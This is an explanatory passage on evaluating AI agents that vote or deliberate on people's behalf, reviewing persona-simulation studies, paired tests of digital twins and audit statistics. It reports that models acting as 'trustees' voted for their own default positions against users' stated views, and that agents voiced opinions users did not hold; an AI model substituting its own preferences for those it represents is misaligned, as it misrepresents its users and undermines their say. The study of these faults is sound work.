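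Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the delegate and trustee roles. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models, all since superseded, then voted on behalf of each person. The proposals covered ten contested subjects, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in drinking water.

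As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each outcome would be for the person, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, it gave each outcome a short-term and a long-term score, combined them using a weight α between 0 and 1, and voted for the outcome with the higher total:

total = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

(Another version used scores for six periods of five years and gave later periods less weight.)

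One biography described Maria, a Republican manager who cared for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude Sonnet voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. With a weight of α on the short term and 1 − α on the long term, the totals are 70 − 15α for yes and 50 + 25α for no. The trustee therefore votes yes whenever the researchers set α below 0.5, giving the long term more weight than the short term.

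Fulay and colleagues also had each model vote without a biography, to find its default position. The table gives the share of votes on contested policies that matched this default. The trustee's votes are heavily weighted towards the long term.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

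All four models voted more often for their own default position when they acted as trustees. On average, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shift varied widely by party and income. Agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62% among Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% among Democratic profiles. It rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

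The trustees had an advantage on subjects where experts agree. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. However, GPT-4o mini moved slightly away from the experts on average across these subjects.

A move towards the model's default isn't necessarily a mistake, since some Republicans on low incomes might be better off with a universal pension even if they would vote against it. But Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that, because the biographies were invented, they could not check whether the delegates predicted real votes or the trustees served real interests. The only evidence that a trustee had served Maria well was the model's own scores, so this test is circular too.

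*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) would let citizens decide how much freedom to give their agents, and compares using an agent to hiring a lawyer. That seems sensible. The tenant might want a trustee to choose the cheaper way of paying for the lift, but a delegate to vote on whether to have one. The operator would then need to know which role she had chosen before testing the agent. If Maria's agent votes yes, it has failed as a delegate but may have succeeded as a trustee. Comparing an agent with its user's stated attitudes tests it as a delegate.

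### Which opinions a check can reach

How much such a comparison can show about an agent depends on whether the user stated the opinion or the model supplied it. When the agent repeats an opinion the tenant stated, the operator can check it against her words. A match shows that the agent relayed what she said, though she may have changed her mind since.

The operator can check a paraphrase in the same way, but only if the record is detailed enough. If the operator has recorded only that the tenant prefers higher rent to a single charge, "I support a rent increase" will pass the check, even though it omits her condition that the increase must end.

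The attitudes that the tenant has already stated are not enough to check an inferred opinion. They can confirm that she has hardly any savings, but not that she therefore prefers higher rent. The operator has to ask her about the lift without showing her what the agent said. Her reply is an elicited opinion, which the operator can compare with the inference. Asking her every question would defeat the agent's purpose of saving her the trouble, but the operator could ask her a random sample.

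This check does not work for a generated opinion. If the operator asks the tenant how she wants to pay for the lift, she will probably answer, but she may have formed her opinion only because she was asked. A match with the agent's answer therefore doesn't show that the agent reported an opinion she already held. The operator can try to find out whether she has an opinion by offering "I have no opinion" as an answer and by asking again a few weeks later. A changed answer would not prove that she had none, since ambivalent people also change their answers. But if she says she has no opinion and her agent has already stated one in her name, the operator can count that as an error, whichever way the agent voted.

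## Persona agents compared with surveys and a real deliberative poll

A distribution test can show that a set of agents is wrong, though it can't establish that an agent is faithful. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested persona agents much as organisers test an assembly. They balanced a panel of agents on demographics and compared its opinions with national surveys. Then they repeated a real deliberative poll with agents in place of the people.

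### A balanced panel with the wrong opinions

The panel had 640 invented Koreans from a public collection of profiles based on census data. Each profile gave a person's age, sex, region, education, occupation, household and a short life story. Jang and colleagues used four profiles for every combination of two sexes, four age groups, four levels of education and five regions.

Each persona chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from two national surveys, which had 3,008 and 2,800 respondents. The table shows the share who chose the position in the first column. GPT-6-sol was the main model, and the last column gives the lowest and highest shares among six models.

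| Position | Survey respondents | GPT-6-sol personas | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before promoting growth | 68% | 90% | 69–100% |
| Solve environmental problems by penalties, not voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | 1–43% |
| Adapt to climate change before expanding renewables | 70% | 97% | 81–100% |
| Develop renewable energy technology before recycling technology | 51% | 12% | 12–71% |
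| Promote flexible work before raising parental-leave benefits | 61% | 100% | 80–100% |
| Expand childcare services before improving the curriculum | 58% | 79% | 43–92% |
| Support families by tax benefits, not cash | 56% | 11% | 2–11% |
| Loosen income limits on housing loans before reserving more homes for young families | 53% | 98% | 16–100% |

The GPT-6-sol personas differed from the survey respondents by 31 points on average. By comparison, if 60% of the public supports a policy, support in a random panel of only 40 people will differ from that figure by about six points on average. On housing, 98% of the GPT-6-sol personas wanted looser income limits, but only 16% of the Qwen 3.8 Flash personas did, so the choice of model determined which side had the majority.

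The gap was similar when averaged over demographic groups (29 points), and no group's average gap was below 21 points. The personas also often got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the human difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. They did no better on the 39 comparisons in which the human groups differed by more than five points, with 14 matches and 19 reversals. For example, 87% of survey respondents with at most a middle-school education put the environment before growth, compared with 68% of those with a graduate education. Among the personas, the figures were 86% and 98%.

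A panel can have the right number of men and women and still misstate their opinions. In the survey, 57% of men and 80% of women put the environment first, so about 68.5% of a panel with equal numbers of each should do the same. Among the personas, 83% of men and 97% of women did, which gives 90% for the same balance. A quota for women on a human assembly brings in women who have their own opinions, but a persona is a woman only because the model's instructions say so, and the model generates the opinion.

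On average, adding personal details beyond basic demographics did not bring the model's answers closer to the survey. The gap was 41 points with no persona and 39 when the model was told to answer as a Korean citizen. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30. With occupation, household and life story added as well, it was 31.

The survey respondents had ranked their first and second choices from longer lists, so part of the gap could have come from limiting the personas to two positions. When Jang and colleagues gave the personas the original questionnaire, the gap on the seven comparable questions was 31 points, slightly more than the 29 points with two positions. A separate panel of 256 American personas differed from Pew survey results by 33 points. A newer model did not necessarily do better, since the much older GPT-4.1-mini had an average gap of 30 points on the Korean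 questions.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), a larger study, found errors of the same kind when it compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. A survey's average answer across all respondents was a more accurate estimate of a particular group's answers than the models' imitation of that group. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. An operator who tested only the overall totals might miss these errors, because large groups dominate the totals.

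### Too little variety within groups

Jang and colleagues also used the original questionnaire to measure how much answers varied within a demographic cell, a group that shares sex, age group, education and region. On three environmental questions with eight or nine options, two GPT-6-sol personas from the same cell chose the same two options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two people from the same cell. For GPT-4.1-mini personas, the figure ranged from 51 to 93%.

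Survey respondents in the same cell gave answers almost as varied as random choices would be. On the question that had them choose two of nine options, two respondents in a cell picked the same pair 3.7% of the time. Random choice would produce a match 2.8% of the time, because nine options make 36 possible pairs.

This limits how faithful a set of identical agents could be. If two people in a cell have a 3.7% chance of choosing the same pair, the squares of the pairs' shares must add up to 0.037. No pair can then be the choice of more than about 19% of people in the cell, because 0.19² is about 0.036. If every agent in that cell gave the same answer, it would match fewer than one user in five, even if it were the most common choice.

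In the United States, models also rely too heavily on party. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in personas' answers as in people's, and that personas of the same party differed too little from one another. Personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those in human samples. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and also found a distorted pattern of beliefs.

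Digital twins estimated public opinion poorly in a Pew Research Center report, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Ratto's models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others, so an operator can't correct the agents by shrinking every group difference by the same amount.

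For a deliberation, the lost variety of opinion may matter more than the wrong totals. A lottery can seat a pensioner who disagrees with most other pensioners, and the assembly then hears her reasons. A deliberation among agents would miss those reasons if the model gave every pensioner's agent the typical pensioner's opinion.

### Agents in discussion

Assembly members deliberate before giving their final opinions, so Jang and colleagues also had the personas deliberate. Each group had six agents, three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds and could read everything said so far. Before the discussion and after each round, the researchers privately asked every agent which side it favoured.

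The transcripts looked like real deliberation. The agents replied to one another and gave more reasons as they went on, and 35 to 50% of them changed sides. A clear majority emerged on six of the seven questions with evenly split groups.

But most of this movement did not depend on the other agents. In a control condition called the "sealed monologue", each agent spoke three times and saw only its own earlier statements. An average of 5.70 of the six GPT-6-sol agents favoured putting the environment before growth after both discussions and monologues. The largest difference was on environmental penalties, which an average of 2.50 agents favoured after a discussion and 1.95 after monologues. Averaged over the questions, the difference was within half an agent per group for five of the six models.

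The starting opinions often made little difference either. In one test with GPT-6-luna, groups whose six agents all began by preferring a better curriculum to more childcare ended with all six preferring more childcare. The survey respondents' split corresponds to 3.5 agents out of six.

Adding one line to the instructions to remind GPT-6-sol agents of their starting position in the first round cut the share who changed sides from about half to 0 or 1%. In the other models, the share fell to between 1 and 27%. An operator could therefore make agents look open-minded or stubborn by changing one line, without learning anything more about their users.

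Ratings of the transcripts did not reveal the problem. Two other models judged monologues at least as highly as discussions for justification, respect and concern for the common good. Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored at least as well as ordinary groups on everything except concern for the common good. These scores are rough, since two human raters agreed only weakly about how well the agents had justified their views. But they give no reason to treat a thoughtful transcript as evidence that the agents influenced one another.

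### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel of 471 people answered surveys before receiving information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberative session. The committee that ran the poll later released the individual records of the first survey. Organisers had drawn the panel from that survey's respondents.

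Jang and colleagues used these records to build 498 agents for each of the six models. They chose the records to match the panel's combined distribution of sex, age and initial opinion, so the people behind the agents met an attitude quota like the one Climate Assembly UK used. But the agents received only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, not their opinion.

The agents answered once with no further information and again after reading short summaries of both sides' arguments. They then discussed the question in 83 groups of six. In a separate run, the same agents produced monologues instead. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

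| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

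At the start, five of the six models differed significantly from the panel. Unusual users cannot explain the difference, because the researchers had matched the people the agents represented to the panel on the opinion they were testing. The same result would be harder to interpret on a platform with open sign-up, where agents might differ from the public because their users do.

By the end, a majority of agents in every model wanted to halt construction, whereas 59% of the real panel wanted to resume it. The researchers also checked whether the models' knowledge of the real outcome had distorted the simulation. All six models could correctly state that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model's results more than two points closer to the panel's, and moved three models' results further away.

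Some models passed a test at one of the three stages, but none passed at more than one. Claude Haiku 5.5 was statistically indistinguishable from the panel at the start, as were GPT-6-luna and Qwen 3.8 Flash after the information stage. But Qwen's 61.4% was close to the panel's 59.3% only because its support had fallen by 28 points while the panel's had risen by two. An operator who tested the Qwen agents only at that stage would have approved a set that was 32 points off before the agents read the summaries and 16 points off after the discussion.

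The agents ranked groups more accurately than they had in the national surveys. Among the real respondents, there were 21 comparisons in which two groups, defined by sex, age, region or party, differed by more than five points. GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna put the more supportive group first in all 21, and the other models did so in 17 or 18. Knowing each person's party, which the profiles in the earlier experiment did not include, may have helped. But the agents for a typical group were still 10 to 32 points away from its real members, an error that a test of ranking alone would miss.

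Another condition comes close to a paired test. After each agent had read the summaries and chosen a side, the researchers told it which side its respondent had taken in the first survey. The two sides matched for 51 to 70% of these agents, depending on the model, while assigning the agents' answers at random would have produced about 50% agreement. The comparison is imperfect because some respondents might have changed their minds after reading the same summaries.

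Telling the agents their respondents' real answers also moved the final totals to within 5 to 8 points of the panel's in five of the six models. Since the agents mostly took the side they were given, this is stronger evidence for the value of asking users what they think than for the models' ability to predict it.

As in the earlier experiments, discussion and monologues led to similar results. A further test suggests that this is because agents discount arguments they think came from other participants. The researchers showed each agent an argument against its position and varied only the label saying who had made it. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own last statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, an argument attributed to another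 participant persuaded fewer agents than the same argument with no label.

The study's agents were built from only five attributes, which makes them close to the simplest kind of persona agent. Agents built from long interviews or surveys might do better. A model given five facts about a person is unlikely to predict that person's view of nuclear power. But it could still have got the totals roughly right if it had learned how Koreans with those attributes tended to answer.

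The simulated discussion was also much more limited than the real one. Each agent spoke three times, for two to four sentences each time, while the panel had three days with expert presentations, question sessions and moderators. The committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could not check whether the agents that changed sides represented people who had done the same. They tested discussion only on Korean questions, and they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

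### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, wants to turn such comparisons into a standard benchmark. In *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, it describes a test of how accurately models predict the opinions of demographic segments. The test compares the predictions with human answers from Global Dialogues, the organisation's series of online deliberations. According to its *Democracy and AI*, six took place in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries.

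The model first receives a description of a segment and some of its real answers. In the organisation's example, the segment is young urban women in the United States, 70% of whom found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. The model then predicts how the same segment answered a new question, such as whether emotional bonds with AI chatbots are acceptable. It gives a percentage for every answer option, and the framework compares these percentages with the segment's real answers. The framework also tests whether more context improves the predictions and whether they are equally accurate for different populations.

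Asking a model for percentages has an advantage over asking hundreds of personas to choose, because the model can give a 60 to 40 split for a group even if nearly every persona it produced for that group would give the majority answer. For the same reason, a model could score well by describing young urban women accurately and still produce unrepresentative agents for them. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the distribution a model gives for a group with the probabilities it assigns to the options when it answers a question, and measures how often the two differ on the most likely answer.

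The organisation says the framework gives users the benchmarks they need to trust a model as "a reliable proxy for your interests". It also proposes a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent would pass if its user could not distinguish the agent's choices from her own. That test would compare an agent with its own user, but the framework as described scores only groups. A model could predict perfectly that 70% of a segment will say yes without identifying which people won't.

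Neither account includes model scores. The first announces plans for a leaderboard. The second, a review of 2025, adds that the framework is running on Weval, the organisation's evaluation platform, and that the organisation will extend the framework in 2026 to agents that act for users.

### Studies that found good matches

Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions about language models. Sen, Lutz and colleagues, in *Missing the Margins*, reviewed 211 papers on whether models represent demographic groups. About 29% reached a positive conclusion and about 30% a negative one. The positive papers were less likely to examine small groups. Only 11% of them included non-binary people, for example, compared with 22% of all the papers. Some models may therefore have passed because researchers did not test them on the groups they represent worst.

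One favourable study, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), gave models a description of a persona, a political text and the experimental condition. The models' ratings reproduced several regular patterns in how people update their beliefs, which suggests that models have learned real connections between people's backgrounds and their political judgements. The paper presents this as a result about aggregates, and says that predicting the right direction of an effect isn't enough because researchers still need human data to estimate its size.

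A good match may also depend on how familiar the question is. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that digital twins still fail systematically on most questions and in results for subgroups, and that models are especially weak on new questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that finding, but its explanation is plausible. A model can learn from the thousands of poll results published on Donald Trump's popularity, but nobody has published a poll on how the tenants of one building want to pay for a lift. An agent set that passes on presidential approval might just be reproducing old polls, so the operator should also test it on a question without a published answer.

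Elections provide such a test, because nobody knows the result in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared predictions for 14 races. The synthetic data predicted the margin between the two parties with a root mean square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The synthetic data were therefore less accurate, though not useless. Even perfect predictions of the state results would not show that the synthetic data could predict how a particular person voted.

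The latent-predisposition method adjusts personas' answers until they match the population's overall results and each party's results, without using any individual's survey answers. Matching those figures is therefore no evidence that the personas are accurate, just as meeting a quota is no evidence that an assembly is representative in other ways. The method also produced more realistic correlations between issues than six other kinds of persona, which is a better sign because the adjustment did not directly target those correlations.

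This can be enough for people who simulate surveys. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), which tested 15 models against seven surveys, argues that simulated data should reproduce population-level patterns, as a representative sample does. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) calibrates personas for the same purpose and says it does not claim to predict individuals. Such results therefore do not show that an agent faithfully represents the particular person it speaks for.

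The operator of the tenants' platform could compare the agents' totals with the tenants' own answers. If the gap were as large as GPT-6-sol's 45 points on housing, at least 18 of the 40 agents would be wrong, and the operator should not let the agents vote. If the totals matched, the operator could rule out that kind of error on that question, but the tenant who can't attend would still not know whether her agent had given her answer or her neighbour's.

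## Comparing each agent with its own user

The only way to find out whether an agent has given the tenant's answer is to ask the tenant. A paired test asks many users and scores each agent only against its own user. Some researchers who ran such tests reported that agents are nearly as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Others reported that agents' answers are only weakly related to how people differ from one another, but both findings can be true of the same agents.

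### How a paired test works

Suppose the tenant has answered 120 questions about the building and her finances. The tester gives her agent 100 of the answers and withholds the other 20. The agent then answers those 20 questions as the tenant, with the same wording and options she was given, and the tester counts how many of its answers match hers. If 14 of the 20 match, the agent's accuracy is 70%.

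That figure is hard to judge alone, because the tenant herself would probably not give the same 20 answers twice. The tester therefore asks her the same questions again about two weeks later. If she repeats 16 of her 20 answers, her test-retest consistency is 80%, and the agent's normalised accuracy is 0.70 / 0.80, or about 88%.

An agent can match a user's answers more often than she matches her own, although people often treat her consistency as a ceiling on the agent's accuracy. If a user would say yes to a question nine times out of ten, her answers on two occasions will agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that always says yes will match her 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.9 / 0.82, or about 110%.

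The tester also has to withhold anything that gives an answer away. Park and colleagues checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and removed 27 survey questions. The interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. Picking up such facts is useful, but a high score on these questions shows little about how the agent answers when its user has told it nothing relevant.

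On a live platform, the operator can avoid withholding anything by asking users a new question. The agents have to answer first, and the users must reply without seeing what their agents said. (A user's rating of an answer she has already read is a different kind of evidence.)

### Park's agents and Twin-2K-500

The best-known result of a paired test is that agents built from two-hour interviews were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. It comes from the first version of a study by Park and colleagues, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), which used GPT-4o. The agents matched 68.85% of the 1,052 participants' answers to 177 General Social Survey questions, and the participants matched 81.25% of their own. Some later papers give the figure as 86%, including one by Wang and colleagues, whose figure is for agents that received survey answers as well as the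 interview.

The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and only the 150 questions that remained after the check for duplicates. Its interview agents have a normalised accuracy of 87%, and agents that also had survey answers reached 92%. Because the set of questions changed too, the newer model may not be the only reason for the small rise in the interview agents' accuracy.

Much of each interview made little difference. When the researchers removed a random 80% of every transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

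Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe how they collected Twin-2K-500, the public dataset that Wang and colleagues later used. The 2,058 participants answered more than 500 questions over four waves, taking about two and a half hours in total. The researchers built the digital twins from answers about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They withheld the answers to a set of classic experiments on judgement, then had participants repeat those experiments in the fourth wave, two to four weeks after first doing them.

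The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, or 87.7% of the human benchmark, according to Wang and colleagues. That looks almost the same as the result for the interview agents, but the two studies scored answers differently. An agent in the General Social Survey test had to choose exactly the same option as its user. The Twin-2K-500 measure gives partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers / range of the scale)

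If a user answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her agent answers 6, the agent scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. An agent can score well under this rule by answering near the middle of the scale. If users' answers were spread evenly over the seven points, an agent that always answered 4 would score about 0.71 on average.

### High scores without knowledge of the user

The same problem affects tests that require an exact match. Suppose 80 of 100 users would say yes to a proposal and every agent says yes, so the agents are 80% accurate. If users repeat their own answers 85% of the time, the agents' normalised accuracy is 94%, which is higher than any figure in the two studies. But the agents are all identical, and each of the 20 users who would say no has an agent that says yes.

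The table compares these agents with two other sets. One gives random answers, with an 80% chance of yes. The other set's answers reflect some real information about its users. They are right for 70 of the 80 users who would say yes and for 12 of the 20 who would say no.

| Agents | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Accuracy for users who would say no | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
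| Always yes | 80% | 94% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Random, 80% yes | 68% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| Partly informed | 82% | 96% | 60% | 74% | 0.46 |

Accuracy hardly distinguishes the informed agents from the ones that always say yes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among yes-users and the accuracy among no-users, separates them clearly because the majority can't dominate it. So does Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

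kappa = (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the average agreement if the agents were randomly shuffled among the users. For agents that always say yes, shuffling changes nothing, so the expected agreement is 80% and kappa is 0. For the informed agents, the expected agreement is about 67%. Their actual agreement of 82% is 46% of the way from there to perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.46.

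The tester can apply the same correction to the users' consistency. If 80% of users said yes on both occasions and 85% repeated their answer, the users' kappa would be 0.53. The informed agents' kappa of 0.46 is 86% of that. The agents that always say yes score 94% of the users' consistency before the correction and zero after it.

Chance-corrected measures such as kappa have their own weakness when almost all users give the same answer. If 98 of 100 users say yes, kappa depends almost entirely on the other two, so the tester needs many more users to get a reliable estimate.

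A tester can also compare agents with simpler ways of producing the answers. The usual baselines are random answers, the most common answer used for every user, the model's answer without any information about the user, and its answer from demographics alone. Only an improvement over the best of these is evidence that what each user told their agent made its answers more accurate.

Applying this to the current results of Park and colleagues changes how close to people the agents appear. The last column shows how much of the gap between the most common answer (59.3%) and people's own consistency (79.5%) each kind of agent closed.

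| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic agents | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview agents | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey agents | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

Giving everybody the same answer already achieves 75% of the human benchmark. The interview agents closed half the remaining gap, so they contain a good deal of information about their users, but describing them as "87% as accurate as the person" greatly overstates how much.

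### The Funhouse Mirrors evaluation

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), four of whom had helped build Twin-2K-500, gave its twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The twins answered the same questions using all of their humans' answers to the original survey.

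| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the original survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins' accuracy is higher than in the original Twin-2K-500 test, but a model that knew nothing about the person came within 1.4 points of the twins' accuracy. The correlation of about 0.2 means the twins explained roughly 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome. Some of that correlation does not come from personal information. A model with no information reached a correlation of 0.080 because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

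Inconsistent human answers don't explain a correlation this low. To allow for them, a tester can divide the correlation by the square root of the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between people's answers on two occasions. If the test-retest correlation were 0.7, a correlation of 0.197 would rise only to about 0.24.

The study of interview agents reported much higher correlations, such as 0.78 for personality traits in its first version. Peng and colleagues point out that these measure something different from their own correlations, because that study calculated the correlation across questions for each person, whereas they calculated it across people for each question.

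Suppose tenants rate three proposals from 1 to 7. They all give repairing the heating a 7 and a rooftop bar a 1, but some rate the lift 3 and others 5. An agent that predicted 7, 1 and 4 for every tenant would correlate almost perfectly with each of them across the three questions, but its predictions would contain no information about which tenants want the lift. LLM-based digital twins show a similar gap. When *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tested other models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks, the correlations across questions were medium to large, much higher than those across people.

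Correlation across people isn't enough on its own either. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic information might answer 3 for both. Twins given full information might answer 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is still one point off for each. In their data, full information raised the correlation on this outcome from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

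The full twins are clearly better for a researcher who wants to know which people feel less in control. But if a platform counts any rating above 4 as support for a proposal, the second person's agent has turned her neutral rating into a vote in favour. Testers therefore need to report both accuracy and correlation.

### Closer to the person or to the model

Another test is whether an agent's answers are closer to its own user's or to those the model gives when it has no information about anyone. In the Funhouse Mirrors study, the full twins' answers differed from their humans' by 25% of the scale on average, but from the uninformed model's by only 17.5%. They were closer still to the demographic twins' answers, differing by about 13%. Giving the model more than 500 answers about a person therefore changed its usual responses only a little.

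Park and colleagues repeated this comparison with 200 of their participants and got the opposite result for their best agents. Agents given interviews and surveys agreed with their own participant 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64%. Demographic agents agreed with their own participant 61% of the time and with the uninformed model 75%.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. The General Social Survey mostly asks about attitudes and circumstances, which a life-story interview or other survey answers often touch on. The 19 new studies covered topics that the twins' original questionnaire may have barely covered. The twins ran mainly on GPT-4.1 and the other agents mainly on Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but not Opus 5.5, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232. Three members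 of Park's team have since founded a company that develops simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

The results probably differ largely because the questions covered different subjects. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, whereas Ahn and colleagues found support for policies relatively easy to predict. This would also explain why neither result can be carried over to a platform that discusses rents.

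The studies also disagree about which users have the most accurate agents. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Among the agents with interviews and surveys, the gaps in accuracy by education and income were under three points, no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. An operator who wants to know how accurate the agents are for particular users will have to measure it.

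### Auditing pairs drawn by lot

An operator with 10,000 users can't ask all of them about every opinion their agents express, but it can ask a random sample. Random selection works better for this audit than for recruiting users, because the operator has a complete list of its users and can give every pair of agent and user a known chance of selection.

The operator should hold the lottery after the agents have answered, so that nobody can improve only the agents that will be checked. The questions should also be drawn at random from those the agents answered in real deliberations. An easier set could inflate the score, and *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) warns that success on some tasks is not enough evidence to expect success on related ones.

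If a share *p* of the *n* audited agents agree with their users, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 400 pairs and 80% agreement, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 400), or about 3.9 percentage points. The operator can report that between 76% and 84% of all the platform's agents would probably have agreed with their users. This holds whether or not the users resemble the public, because the claim is only about the users.

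The margin is much wider for small groups. If 7.5% of users belong to a linguistic minority, a random audit of 400 pairs will include about 30 of them. With 80% agreement among those 30, the margin is about 14 points, so the true figure could be as low as 66% or as high as 94%. The operator would have to audit about 400 members of the minority to bring the margin down to 3.9 points for this group as well. A proportional quota would not help, since it would only guarantee that the audit includes 30 of them.

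The operator can instead draw 400 pairs from the minority and 400 from everybody else, then weight the results by each group's share of users. If agreement is 60% in the minority and 82% among the others, agreement across the whole platform is 0.075 × 60% + 0.925 × 82%, or about 80%. If the operator reported only the 80%, readers would not learn that the agents were wrong about two in five members of the minority.

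Asking fewer users more questions is cheaper but less informative. An agent with a poor description of its user tends to be wrong repeatedly, so ten answers from one pair provide less information than one answer from each of ten pairs. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of questions per user and *r* is the correlation between an agent's successes on different questions. With 40 users, ten questions each and a correlation of 0.1, the 400 answers are equivalent to about 210 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from 3.9 to 5.4 percentage points.

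Sampling makes little sense for the 40 tenants in the building. An audit of 20 of them would still have a margin of error of about 13 points, even after adjusting for the sample being half the tenants, and asking the other 20 would remove the sampling error.

An audit result is an average, so the tenant can learn from it only how often agents like hers are right. If the operator knows nothing else about her, 80% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that her agent gives the answer she would give to a question of the same kind. The operator has to ask her many questions to measure her own agent's accuracy. If the agent matches 16 of her 20 answers, its long-run accuracy on such questions could still plausibly be from about 58% to 92%.

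### Correcting the totals

An operator can also use the audited answers to improve the estimate of what all users think, with a method called prediction-powered inference. Wang and colleagues applied it to their digital twins. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) places the method in a tradition of survey sampling that goes back to the 1980s. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply the same principle to research with language models, keeping human answers as the gold standard and using model answers only to add information.

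For an average, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give a formula with two parts:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *Ŷ*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ⱼ − *Ŷ*ⱼ)

*Ŷ* is an agent's answer and *Y* is its user's answer, with 1 for a vote in favour and 0 for a vote against. The first part is the average answer of all *N* agents. The second is the average difference between the user's answer and the agent's in the *n* audited pairs.

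Suppose 70% of 10,000 agents support a proposal, and an audit of 400 pairs produces these results.

| | User in favour | User against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in favour | 224 | 60 | 284 |
| Agent against | 20 | 96 | 116 |
| Total | 244 | 156 | 400 |

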